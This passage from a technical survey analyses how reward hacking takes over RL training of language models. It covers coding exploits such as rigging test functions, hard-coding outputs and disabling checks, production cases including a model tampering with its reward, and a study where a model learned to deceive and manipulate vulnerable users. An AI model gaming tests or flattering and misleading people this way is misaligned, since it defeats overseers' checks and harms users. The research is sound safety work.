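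GRPO has no value estimate that could grow without bound, and a group that contains only exploits produces no update. The last column of the table shows how common such groups become. In the remaining groups, a failed answer still gets a large negative advantage, which pushes the exploit rate closer to 100%.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for prompts that the model can also solve honestly. Suppose 12 answers in a group are exploits, four are correct, and all 16 earn 3.5 points. GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero, so the reward from this group doesn't help the exploits displace the correct programs. A drug-like error would keep favouring the exploits. Exploits can still gain on such a prompt through updates from other prompts, as in the experiments on shared parameters. A good test would therefore train only on prompts where the model already passes every time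 and check whether the share of exploits keeps rising.

### A value model that lags

A value model's estimate takes time to adjust to a new source of reward. Suppose exploits suddenly dominate the responses to a prompt, and the value model closes 10% of the gap between its estimate and the true average reward at each step. An initial gap of 3 points would shrink to about 0.3 after 22 steps and 0.03 after 44. With a slower value model, the gap would last longer but still shrink toward zero.

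The more serious possibility is a value model that can never represent what the exploit earns, like the agent with one shared multiplier in Shimomura and colleagues' simulation. Even then, the exploit need not act like a drug. Suppose the baseline is stuck at 0.5 on a prompt where exploits and honest solutions both earn 3.5. Every accepted answer then always has an advantage of +3. But the probabilities of all answers can't rise together, because they sum to 1, so the average update is zero. Sampling noise can still shift the balance between exploits and honest solutions, but in no consistent direction.

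In Redish's model, a drug's stored value can rise on its own, whereas a policy-gradient update depends on how an output's reward compares with that of the alternatives. A lasting error would therefore favour exploits only if it applied to them and not to equally rewarded honest solutions.

Because of how PPO weights prediction errors, a value model that undervalues only exploits can weaken the reinforcement of an exploit, even though it seems to meet this condition. Suppose the expected reward on a prompt is 0.5, and 20 tokens before the end of its answer the model commits to an exploit that earns 3.5. If the value model predicts the exploit's reward, its estimate rises from 0.5 to 3.5 at that token, which gets an advantage of 3. If it still predicts 0.5 until the reward arrives, the prediction error of 3 occurs at the last token. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the token that committed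 to the exploit then gets an advantage of only $3 \times 0.95^{20}$, or about 1.1.

The value model's failure to predict the reward therefore weakens reinforcement of the choice that earned it. The prediction error mostly reinforces the closing tokens, which the policy may have been nearly certain to produce anyway. At $\lambda = 1$, the token for that choice gets the full 3 points in both cases, so the value model's mistake gives the exploit no extra advantage over an honest solution.

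### A score that keeps rising

The ceiling on reward is weaker or absent when a learned reward model supplies the score. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident language, a more confident answer may always score a little higher. Suppose the average score rises by 0.1 at each step and the baseline equals the previous step's average. The learner's average score then exceeds the baseline by 0.1 at every step, even though the baseline is only one step behind.

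The prediction errors persist because the model's outputs keep changing, although an observer who saw only the errors could mistake this for Redish's drug term. If the model kept producing the same answers, the baseline would reach their score and the error would disappear, whereas a drug term would keep producing an error from an identical dose. The closest animal result is that Pascoli and colleagues' mice learned a larger value from the longer stimulation, which was a larger reward.

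Researchers could distinguish the two cases in a language model by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of high-scoring answers while training only the value model. If the positive errors disappear, the earlier errors came from rising scores or ordinary lag. The escalation can still do great harm, because it rewards increasingly extreme outputs for as long as the score rises.

### Division by the standard deviation

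GRPO's rescaling comes closest to a signal that learning does not shrink. Consider eight answers, seven with a score of 10.00 and one with 10.01. The average is 10.00125, so the best answer beats it by only 0.00875. The standard deviation is also tiny, at $0.01 \times \sqrt{7}/8 \approx 0.0033$, and the advantage is

$$\frac{0.00875}{0.0033} \approx \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65.$$

Seven scores of zero and one score of 1 give the same advantage. In general, the average squared advantage in a group is 1 whenever the scores differ at all. The signal therefore keeps its strength as the scores converge and disappears only when they are identical.

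Verifiers that give only two scores produce many ties, but small bonuses can break them. Suppose developers add 0.01 points for a short program. One exploit among 15 legitimate solutions might then score 3.51 while the others score 3.50. The exploit's advantage would be about 3.9, the same as it would get as the only success among 15 failures. Without division by the group's standard deviation, its advantage would be about 0.009.

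A difference this small can decide whether exploits displace honest solutions. If the two outputs in the earlier calculation are an exploit and an honest solution, then with standardised advantages the exploit takes over in the same time whether it leads by 0.01 points or by a whole point. Under plain policy gradient, the takeover is 100 times slower with a lead of 0.01 than with a lead of one point, so it could fail to happen during the run.

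Many implementations limit the effect by adding a small constant to the standard deviation. The constant determines roughly how small a difference in reward can be and still produce a strong update. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantage in the eight-answer example falls only from 2.65 to 2.57, but it would fall to 0.66 if the lead were 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

Standardisation still differs from Redish's drug term in two ways. The advantages in each group always average zero, so some answers have negative advantages whenever others have positive ones. The formula also doesn't distinguish exploits from honest solutions, and would reinforce honest solutions just as strongly if they had the extra hundredth of a point. If the small differences are random noise, they push training in no consistent direction. They become dangerous when exploits get a small but systematic bonus, or when a learned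 reward model keeps giving slightly higher scores to more extreme answers. Standardisation then keeps the update large even though the gain in score is trivial.

### Which parts of the analogy hold

PPO uses the same kind of prediction error as Redish's model of ordinary reward learning, before he adds the drug term. When PPO's value model learns to recognise an exploit, the prediction error moves from the final reward to the token where the policy commits to the exploit, as a dopamine signal moves from food to the cue that predicts it.

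A reward exploit only loosely resembles compulsive use. It can crowd out other behaviour and persist after its reward has become routine, but this can happen because the model has almost stopped sampling alternatives. Rising scores and standardised advantages can also keep reinforcing the exploit for a long time. Both effects depend on differences between outputs, and changing the scoring or the advantage formula can remove them.

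When an exploit earns a fixed maximum reward, a working value model or a group average can cancel that reward, and neither PPO nor GRPO contains a term that keeps the exploit's error above zero. The central claim of the addiction explanation is false for such exploits. Even for drugs, the evidence that value grows without limit is weak. Developers who see an exploit keep gaining on honest solutions late in training should therefore look for a small difference in reward between the two, or for an effect of updates on other prompts.

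## When exploits take over in coding tasks

Exploits took over some recent coding runs within a hundred steps and stayed rare in others, even when the loopholes were similar. How often the exploit appears before training explains only part of the difference. It also matters whether the model can solve the problems honestly, and whether the same exploit works on all of them.

### From one answer in a thousand to most answers

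In *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post, exploits took over in every observed run with the overwritable test function. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda later presented the work in a workshop paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

The post counts a run as taken over once a training step contains more exploits than correct answers. Qwen3-4B reached that point after about 80 to 100 steps of a 200-step run. At the starting rate of 0.09%, it had almost certainly sampled the exploit long before then, so most of the delay was slow growth from a small base, as the sampling explanation predicts. In case the model had only memorised the name `run_tests()`, the final evaluation replaced it with names from a list of ten similar ones. The trained models still exploited the loophole in 79% of their answers. The untrained model almost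 never did, and neither did models trained with the loophole closed.

Another 14% of the trained models' answers were correct programs that also defined their own test function. This doesn't increase the reward for a correct program, but a model that always does it also gets full reward when its program is wrong. If a model solves a problem half the time, its honest answers earn 2.0 points on average, while the same programs with a rigged test function at the end earn 3.5.

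This is an example of the leakage effect in the growth condition for the hacked share, because training the model away from buggy honest attempts also moves it towards the rigged function. Honest solutions may then disappear because, once almost every answer contains a rigged function, correct and incorrect programs earn the same reward, so the reward no longer maintains the model's ability to write correct ones. In some runs, correct programs with their own test functions did decline late in training, while plain exploits increased.

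Models trained with changed prompts still exploited the loophole. One variant explained that `run_tests()` raises an error if any test fails, and the resulting model exploited the loophole about 21% of the time. Because *Steering RL Training* ran each variant only once, the lower rate may be due to chance rather than the wording.

### Competition from honest solutions

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, which used the same reward formula, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct first tried to rewrite the tests. These attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained real checks, which the models' own programs could not pass. After about ten steps, both models mostly tried to solve the problems instead, but they seldom succeeded on medium and hard ones. Exploits that used print statements took over from about step 25. Both models went through these three phases with all five random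 seeds.

The paper suggests that the honest attempts in the middle phase indirectly taught the models what a passing output looks like. Ordinary selection could produce the same pattern, because rewrites with real checks usually earn no extra reward and die out, while a rare print-only rewrite earns full reward and spreads from a much lower starting frequency. Counting print-only rewrites during the middle phase would help decide between the two explanations. If they grew steadily from the start, selection would be enough to explain the pattern.

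Two further experiments varied how well honest solutions could compete with exploits. In the first, the models trained on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving problems honestly and exploits never took over, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still switched to exploits. The second experiment capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase and made exploits take over earlier in both models.

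The cap experiment weakened only the reinforcement of honest solutions and left the loophole and the reward for using it unchanged. This brought the takeover forward, as the sampling explanation predicts. A drug-like error should let an exploit displace honest solutions even when they are plentiful, but this did not happen with Phi-4-mini-instruct on the easier problems.

The same paper gives some evidence against a strong version of the learned-knowledge explanation. It uses pairs of everyday sentences to build three directions in the models' activations, for taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being evaluated. Activation along the shortcut direction rose closely with the exploit rate, while the other two tracked it more weakly and less consistently. If exploits grew because the models were learning about their evaluator, we would expect activation along the evaluation direction to rise too.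 The test is not decisive, because knowing that something will check an answer is different from knowing what the check misses.

Other experiments also found that competition from correct solutions affects hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda report in a workshop paper that including easier problems can reduce it. However, in the runs by Deng and colleagues, presenting the easiest problems first led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders did. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers remain to compete with an exploit the model has already found. Easy problems therefore seem to help mainly when they are mixed with hard ones.

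Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested the effect of difficulty in a simpler setting without code. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote short texts that had to meet checkable requirements, such as exactly five sentences and no commas. The training reward also included a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". Each run lasted 100 steps, and the table shows when half of the outputs contained the word.

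| How the visible task was scored | Model's success at it | Steps until half of outputs contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every requirement must be met | almost none | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | perfect from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement is enough | perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

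The exploit grew most slowly when the model could still improve at the visible task. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the visible task and the hidden bonus compete for the limited information in each update. If the model always fails or always succeeds at the visible task, that task produces no differences in reward, and the hidden bonus alone determines the update. Banning the letter "v" in the prompt prohibited the exploit, because "silver" contains that letter, but it also made the visible task harder, and the model turned to the hidden bonus more readily.

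The finding that very easy tasks do not protect the keyword runs probably does not carry over to LeetCode, where easy problems can protect a run from the exploit. In the keyword runs, the hidden bonus is added to the task reward, so a perfect text earns more if it contains "silver". On LeetCode, an honest correct solution already earns the maximum reward, so when all the answers to an easy problem are correct, a rigged test function cannot earn more.

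### How much does the starting rate matter?

Prime Intellect also varied how common the exploit was before training. In these runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of outputs contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
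| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but all of them became more frequent. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of outputs at step 100 and was still rising. For words with a frequency above about 1%, each doubling of frequency cut three to five steps from the time they took.

These figures roughly fit the growth equation for standardised advantages, under which the delay is inversely proportional to the square root of the starting rate. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "Forgotten", so it should have taken about five times as long, and it took four times as long. The plain growth equation predicts a delay 25 times as long. The main exception is "Tuesday", which was half as common as "Copper" and should have taken about 64 steps under the square-root rule.

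Imprecise frequency measurements may explain that exception. The measured frequencies are all whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that they come from 640 sampled stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in one story and "Copper" in two. A true frequency of 0.06% for "Tuesday" would fit the observed delay, and a word that rare would still appear in a sample of 640 stories about a third of the time. Measuring the starting rate of a rare exploit takes far more than 640 samples.

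Deng and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the initial rate is informative, but find that it is not enough to predict when hacking reaches half of rollouts in coding. They collected 325 runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, covering 33 combinations of model, problem order and training settings. The runs produced over 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU hours.

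The two results are compatible. Prime Intellect kept the model and prompt the same and changed only the rewarded word, so the initial rate was the main difference between runs. The coding runs also differed in how well the model could solve the problems, how strongly each update changed it, and how readily exploits spread between problems. Any of these can outweigh a modest difference in the starting rate.

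The starting rate also depends on how hacking is defined. Deng and colleagues count failed attempts to rig the tests, as well as correct programs with rigged tests, so some of the initial "hacks" earn no extra reward. The early rewrites in *From Rebound to Remedy* are the extreme case, because they were common but nearly always failed. A useful starting rate would count only outputs that earn a high reward because of the exploit.

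### Spread from one problem to another

The LeetCode environment used by Deng and colleagues has 992 problems, and a typical step covers 16 of them, so one pass through all the problems takes 62 steps. The runs with the 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 190 steps, which means the model saw each problem only about three times. An exploit cannot take over in so few passes through repeated reinforcement on each problem separately. Most of its growth on any given problem must come from updates on other problems. Like SimHack's fitted rule, these figures do not show whether the exploit spreads through shared parameters alone or through knowledge of what the evaluator misses.

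The same study's "lazy" environment has a second loophole. The prompt displays a few example tests and asks for the most minimal code that passes them, and passing those examples alone earns full reward. Before training, most programs that passed the examples but failed the full tests were ordinary wrong solutions. Clear cases of hard-coding the expected outputs were much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate during training.

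Hard-coding the displayed outputs overtook ordinary wrong solutions, even though the wrong solutions were more common at the start. A particular wrong algorithm is useful for one problem, whereas hard-coding works on any problem with displayed examples. The same pattern appeared in the tiny multiplication model, where wrong answers spread when the verifier accepted them on many problems.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a counterexample. The group built an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to get reinforcement learning to produce hacking. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily in supervised fine-tuning.

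Exploits took over in a Qwen 3 model in every run of *Steering RL Training*, so the model family alone cannot explain the difference. The difference probably arose because the overwritable test function gave the model one trick that worked on every problem. With 26 types of exploit, each type may have worked on too few problems for updates on other problems to reinforce it much. An experiment could test this by varying the number of exploit types while keeping the number of exploitable problems fixed.

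### Variation between identical runs

Even five runs of a set-up can give a poor estimate of when further runs will reach onset. Deng and colleagues repeatedly used five of their ten runs of each set-up to estimate the median onset of the other five. The average error was 45% in the set-up that ordered problems from least to most hack-prone, and 40% in the one with 32 rollouts per prompt. Comparing a single run that includes a change with a single run that doesn't could therefore easily be misleading.

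SimHack was more accurate than the estimates from the five real runs in most set-ups. Its errors ranged from 8% to 19%, except in one set-up where both methods had an error of exactly zero. That set-up used less than half the usual learning rate. The study records the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches the threshold, so the zeros probably mean that exploits never reached half of rollouts. Without this set-up, SimHack's average error rises from 11.3% to 12.9%, still well below that of the real runs, which rises from 23.5% to 26.9%.

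SimHack's advantage over five real runs nearly disappears for early takeovers. A developer deciding how long to train needs to know when the earliest takeovers happen more than when a typical one does. In estimating the step by which a fifth of runs had reached onset, SimHack had an error of 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs, on a measure that penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates.

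SimHack takes little compute. Its ten reference runs with the smaller model took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs with the larger model, so it is practical to compare training set-ups in advance, including different orders of the same problems. But the reference runs must use the same environment and pool of problems as the planned run, and must already contain the exploit. SimHack can therefore estimate when an exploit will take over only if the exploit is already known.

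### Exploits that come from earlier training data

In *Countdown-Code*, the model gets a set of numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks the result. The model can edit both files, so instead of solving the puzzle, it can change the target to something easier or make the check always return `True`. A program can easily compute the true reward by comparing the answer with the original puzzle.

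The study first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight instruction-tuned models. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six improved at the puzzle, even though the loophole was available to them too.

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning, and the next experiment imitated this practice. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the answers, and the 15,599 that passed the check became the training data. In about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190 examples, o4-mini had failed to find a solution and had altered the check instead.

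After this fine-tuning, the models' hacking rates were still close to zero. During reinforcement learning, the rates peaked at 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had hacked when trained directly. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model with seven or eight billion parameters that did not learn to hack.

The examples also influenced which exploit took over. Almost every exploit by the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the check, which was one of the tricks in the o4-mini data. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found an exploit without any examples, changed the target every time. This fits the sampling explanation well, because training amplified whichever exploit the model could already produce.

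The proportion of hacked examples appears to matter more than their number. In a further experiment, *Countdown-Code* fixed the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Exploits generally appeared later with 5% than with the higher proportions, but Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking nearly 80% of the time in all three cases. The 5% dataset contained only 100 different hacked examples. The larger dataset used earlier contained about twice as many, yet the same model hacked less than 20% of the time after training on it. That dataset also contained far more honest solutions, which could have made the model better at solving the puzzle and so reduced the advantage of exploits.

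Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in about 60% of its answers after direct reinforcement learning. When it was first fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, 5% of which were hacks, its hacking rate levelled off at only about 19% during reinforcement learning. This may be because the 1,900 honest solutions did more to help the model solve puzzles than the 100 hacks did to encourage cheating.

Llama-3.1-8B's honesty in this environment depended on its training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained it and three other open-weight models on synthetic documents about a coding environment and how its tests could fail. They followed this with clean instruction tuning and then 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard competition problems. The prompts during reinforcement learning did not mention reward hacking, but all four models developed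 exploits. Llama-3.1-8B's main exploit was to end the test program early with a success status.

The two Llama-3.1-8B results differ in problem difficulty as well as earlier training data. The competition problems were so hard that the models found few real solutions, whereas most models in *Countdown-Code* could improve without exploits. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the same documents and then on easier problems would show whether knowledge of the loopholes is enough for exploits to take over.

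These studies suggest how the sampling and learned-knowledge explanations could be combined. Documents and examples can give a model the knowledge to produce its first exploits, and the feedback loop of sampling and reinforcement can then make them common. Beigi and colleagues add that reinforcement learning itself may increase this knowledge before exploits become common.

### Production runs

Large developers have begun to disclose reward hacking in the training of their released models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It also kept adding caveats to gain a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments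 and resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared.

The problem affected more than one training run. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and hacks and configuration errors appeared faster than staff could fix them. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments. This figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks, so it is not the share that a model could exploit.

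*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, gives exploit rates for a large training run. Its larger model has about a trillion parameters and trained on programming, office work, visual design and cybersecurity. In early experiments on repairing software, the model often looked for a published fix instead of working one out, by installing newer versions of the package, copying the project's current source code, or searching discussions of the original bug.

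Xiaomi closed these routes before the final run. During the run, a grading model set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, and the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2%. Each step contained about 25,000 rollouts, so 2% would still be roughly 500 hacks per step. The true number could be higher, because the figure includes only hacks that the grader confirmed.

Some bad habits were also harder to classify than a rigged test function. When Xiaomi trained a smaller model without the grader that compared solutions, the model increasingly suppressed errors, loosened validation and added code for situations that might never arise. These changes can help a program pass its tests without making it plainly wrong, so they fall between an honest solution and an exploit. The small experiments exclude such cases by design so that exploits can be counted reliably.

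The number of steps before exploits take over in a small experiment is a poor guide to how many a run of this size would need. In the LeetCode environment, Qwen3-4B produced between 20,000 and 26,000 answers before exploits took over, about as many as the MiMo run produced in a single step. An exploit with a probability of 0.01% would appear in about 2.5% of batches of 256 rollouts, but in 92% of batches of 25,000. Large runs are therefore likely to find even very rare exploits almost immediately. How fast those exploits then grow depends on the size of each update and on how many environments share the flaw.

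Mixing many environments can also hide a takeover. In the small experiments, every problem has the loophole, so an exploit can spread to nearly all outputs. In a production run, a flaw might affect one environment in a hundred, and exploits could take over that environment completely while making up only 1% of all rollouts. A low overall rate like the one in the MiMo run is therefore compatible with severe hacking in a few environments.

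Anthropic trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 environments that models had hacked in earlier production runs or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In later simulations, the model attacked computer systems to complete a task and tampered with its own reward function. It behaved worse in the cybersecurity simulations than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

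This is the best evidence so far that a large model's hacking can generalise beyond the original loopholes. The model must have learned something broader than a few fixed tricks, because those alone would not explain its attacks on systems unlike those in training. It may have learned what evaluators miss, but a general tendency to pursue high scores would produce the same behaviour. The 80 environments were chosen because they were hackable, so they would have reinforced that tendency far more than an ordinary training mix.

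## Exploits of learned reward models in RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, which might give one answer 2.31 points and a slightly longer one 2.34. An exploit can therefore work to varying degrees, whereas a coding exploit either passes a set of unit tests or fails. Sampled answers always vary in length and in how much they agree with the user, so training can start amplifying these features without first finding a rare trick.

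A reward model's score often has no upper limit, and it is least reliable on the kinds of outputs that training comes to favour. The reward model learns from comparisons between answers from an earlier version of the language model. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation pushes the language model towards outputs that were rare in those comparisons, where superficial features can dominate the score.

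### Why length drifts and rare tricks take off

When training maximises reward minus a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\eta r}$. Here $r$ is the answer's reward, and the optimisation strength $\eta$ is 1 divided by the penalty coefficient.

Suppose a rare trick initially appears in 0.09% of answers and earns one extra point. Its odds are then multiplied by $e^{\eta}$. Suppose also that answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, and that the reward model adds one point for every 200 tokens. For each unit of $\eta$, the mean rises by the variance times the reward per token, which is $100^2/200 = 50$ tokens, while the standard deviation stays the same.

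| Optimisation strength $\eta$ | Share of answers with the rare trick | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 400 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 550 |
| 6 | 27% | 700 |
| 9 | 88% | 850 |
| 12 | 99% | 1,000 |

Use of the trick barely changes for a long time and then rises quickly, whereas length grows by the same amount in every row. If readers prefer longer answers only up to about 600 tokens, the true reward rises and then falls, while the training reward keeps rising.

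### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to define the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then used PPO to train GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

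They measured how far training had moved the model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward, set to zero at the start, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, is zero, which gives

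$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

For illustration, take $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The peak is then at $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$.

| KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 0.65 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.50 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 600 | 24.5 | −0.49 |

The gain in true reward falls to zero when $d$ reaches $e \approx 2.7$ times its value at the peak, whatever the coefficients. In runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In a run that peaks at step 1,000, true reward would therefore change gradually around the peak, staying within 10% of its best value from about step 590 to step 1,480, and the entire gain would be lost by about step 2,720.

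Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall in true reward. If the errors are independent of quality, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the true reward still rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep favouring length after it stops helping.

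Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 245 and raises the best true reward from 0.74 to 1.25. A larger language model, by contrast, reached its peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping the run early.

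### What later studies confirmed and changed

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the results of these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The evidence that the true reward rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm.

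Wolf and colleagues saw a more severe fall with PPO and a small language model (410 million parameters). After a single round of training, the gold reward dropped below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on what the data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

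$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve improves only as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$. Beyond a certain $K$, further optimisation has no more information about quality to use.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data $M$ affects true reward, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As $M$ rose 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable true reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well.

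Their result suggests setting the KL budget near $\log M$, but this doesn't apply directly to PPO. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a language model. Picking the best of 8,192 answers produces a KL divergence of only about 8, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL for the same improvement.

### Longer answers

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models against Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent open reward model. Responses grew steadily longer throughout training. The table shows scores and response lengths on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, before and after training.

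| Model and benchmark | Score | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 → 90.6 | 1,171 → 2,343 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 → 85.8 | 1,139 → 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 → 33.9 | 737 → 1,993 |

Most of the extra length was unnecessary. When Li and colleagues discounted the reward for length, Qwen3-8B scored even higher on Arena-Hard, 92.8, with answers of 1,178 tokens. Length doubled in these runs even though a squashing function kept the reward between 0 and 1.

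Reward models differ in how much they favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared scores for short correct answers, wrong answers, and correct answers padded to an average of 477 words. An older reward model favoured padding, while some of the best current ones overcorrected and penalised it.

Correcting for length can also make a model more confident but less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the same Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

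Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to prefer answers that sound confident. Confidence rose only slightly, and the loss of accuracy could partly come from the answers being shorter. Still, the penalty hid the original symptom and made the model less reliable.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, because the outcome depends on what the language model writes after training. They found that none of 30 published studies of such corrections reported enough evidence to tell the two apart.

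### Flattery and users who can be manipulated

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Like length, it comes in degrees, but some users reward flattery and others object to it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a model directly on users' reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and they selected the conversations with the best and worst feedback. They then trained the model on these conversations with KTO, a method that learns from examples labelled good or bad, and used the updated model in the next round.

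In the study's four settings, simulated users discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings, sought advice about a risky action or raised political questions. The model could win positive feedback from them by harmful means. For example, users disliked hearing that a booking had failed but could not see the error message, so the model learned to tell them that failed bookings had succeeded. In the therapy setting, it encouraged drug use, violence and theft. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued.

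In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful answers, and the model could see notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to identify them and treated the others appropriately. Given the same message from a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife, the trained model offered to help him explore the causes if the notes described him as independent, but told him that his staff and family were to blame if the notes described him as gullible.

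This is one of the clearest cases of a model learning about its evaluator, because the exploit depends on recognising who will reward it. A harmful reply gets good feedback from a gullible user and bad feedback from an independent one, so training strengthens whatever distinguishes the two cases. Sampling and reinforcement could still have built that knowledge, since KTO had only the model's own random variation to work with.

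Williams and colleagues then mixed standard safety data into every round. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made them look safer than they were. This is probably because the safety data and the tests both use ordinary prompts, so a model can behave well on them and still manipulate users whose notes mark them as vulnerable. Even without safety data, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on these tests as it had before training.

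The main limitation is that the users were simulated, and the notes made the vulnerable ones easy to recognise. In follow-up experiments with subtler cues and half of the users manipulable, the model behaved similarly, although in some it had slightly more trouble telling users apart. The 2% figure therefore shows that a model can target a small minority, but not how often this would happen with real users. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

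### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

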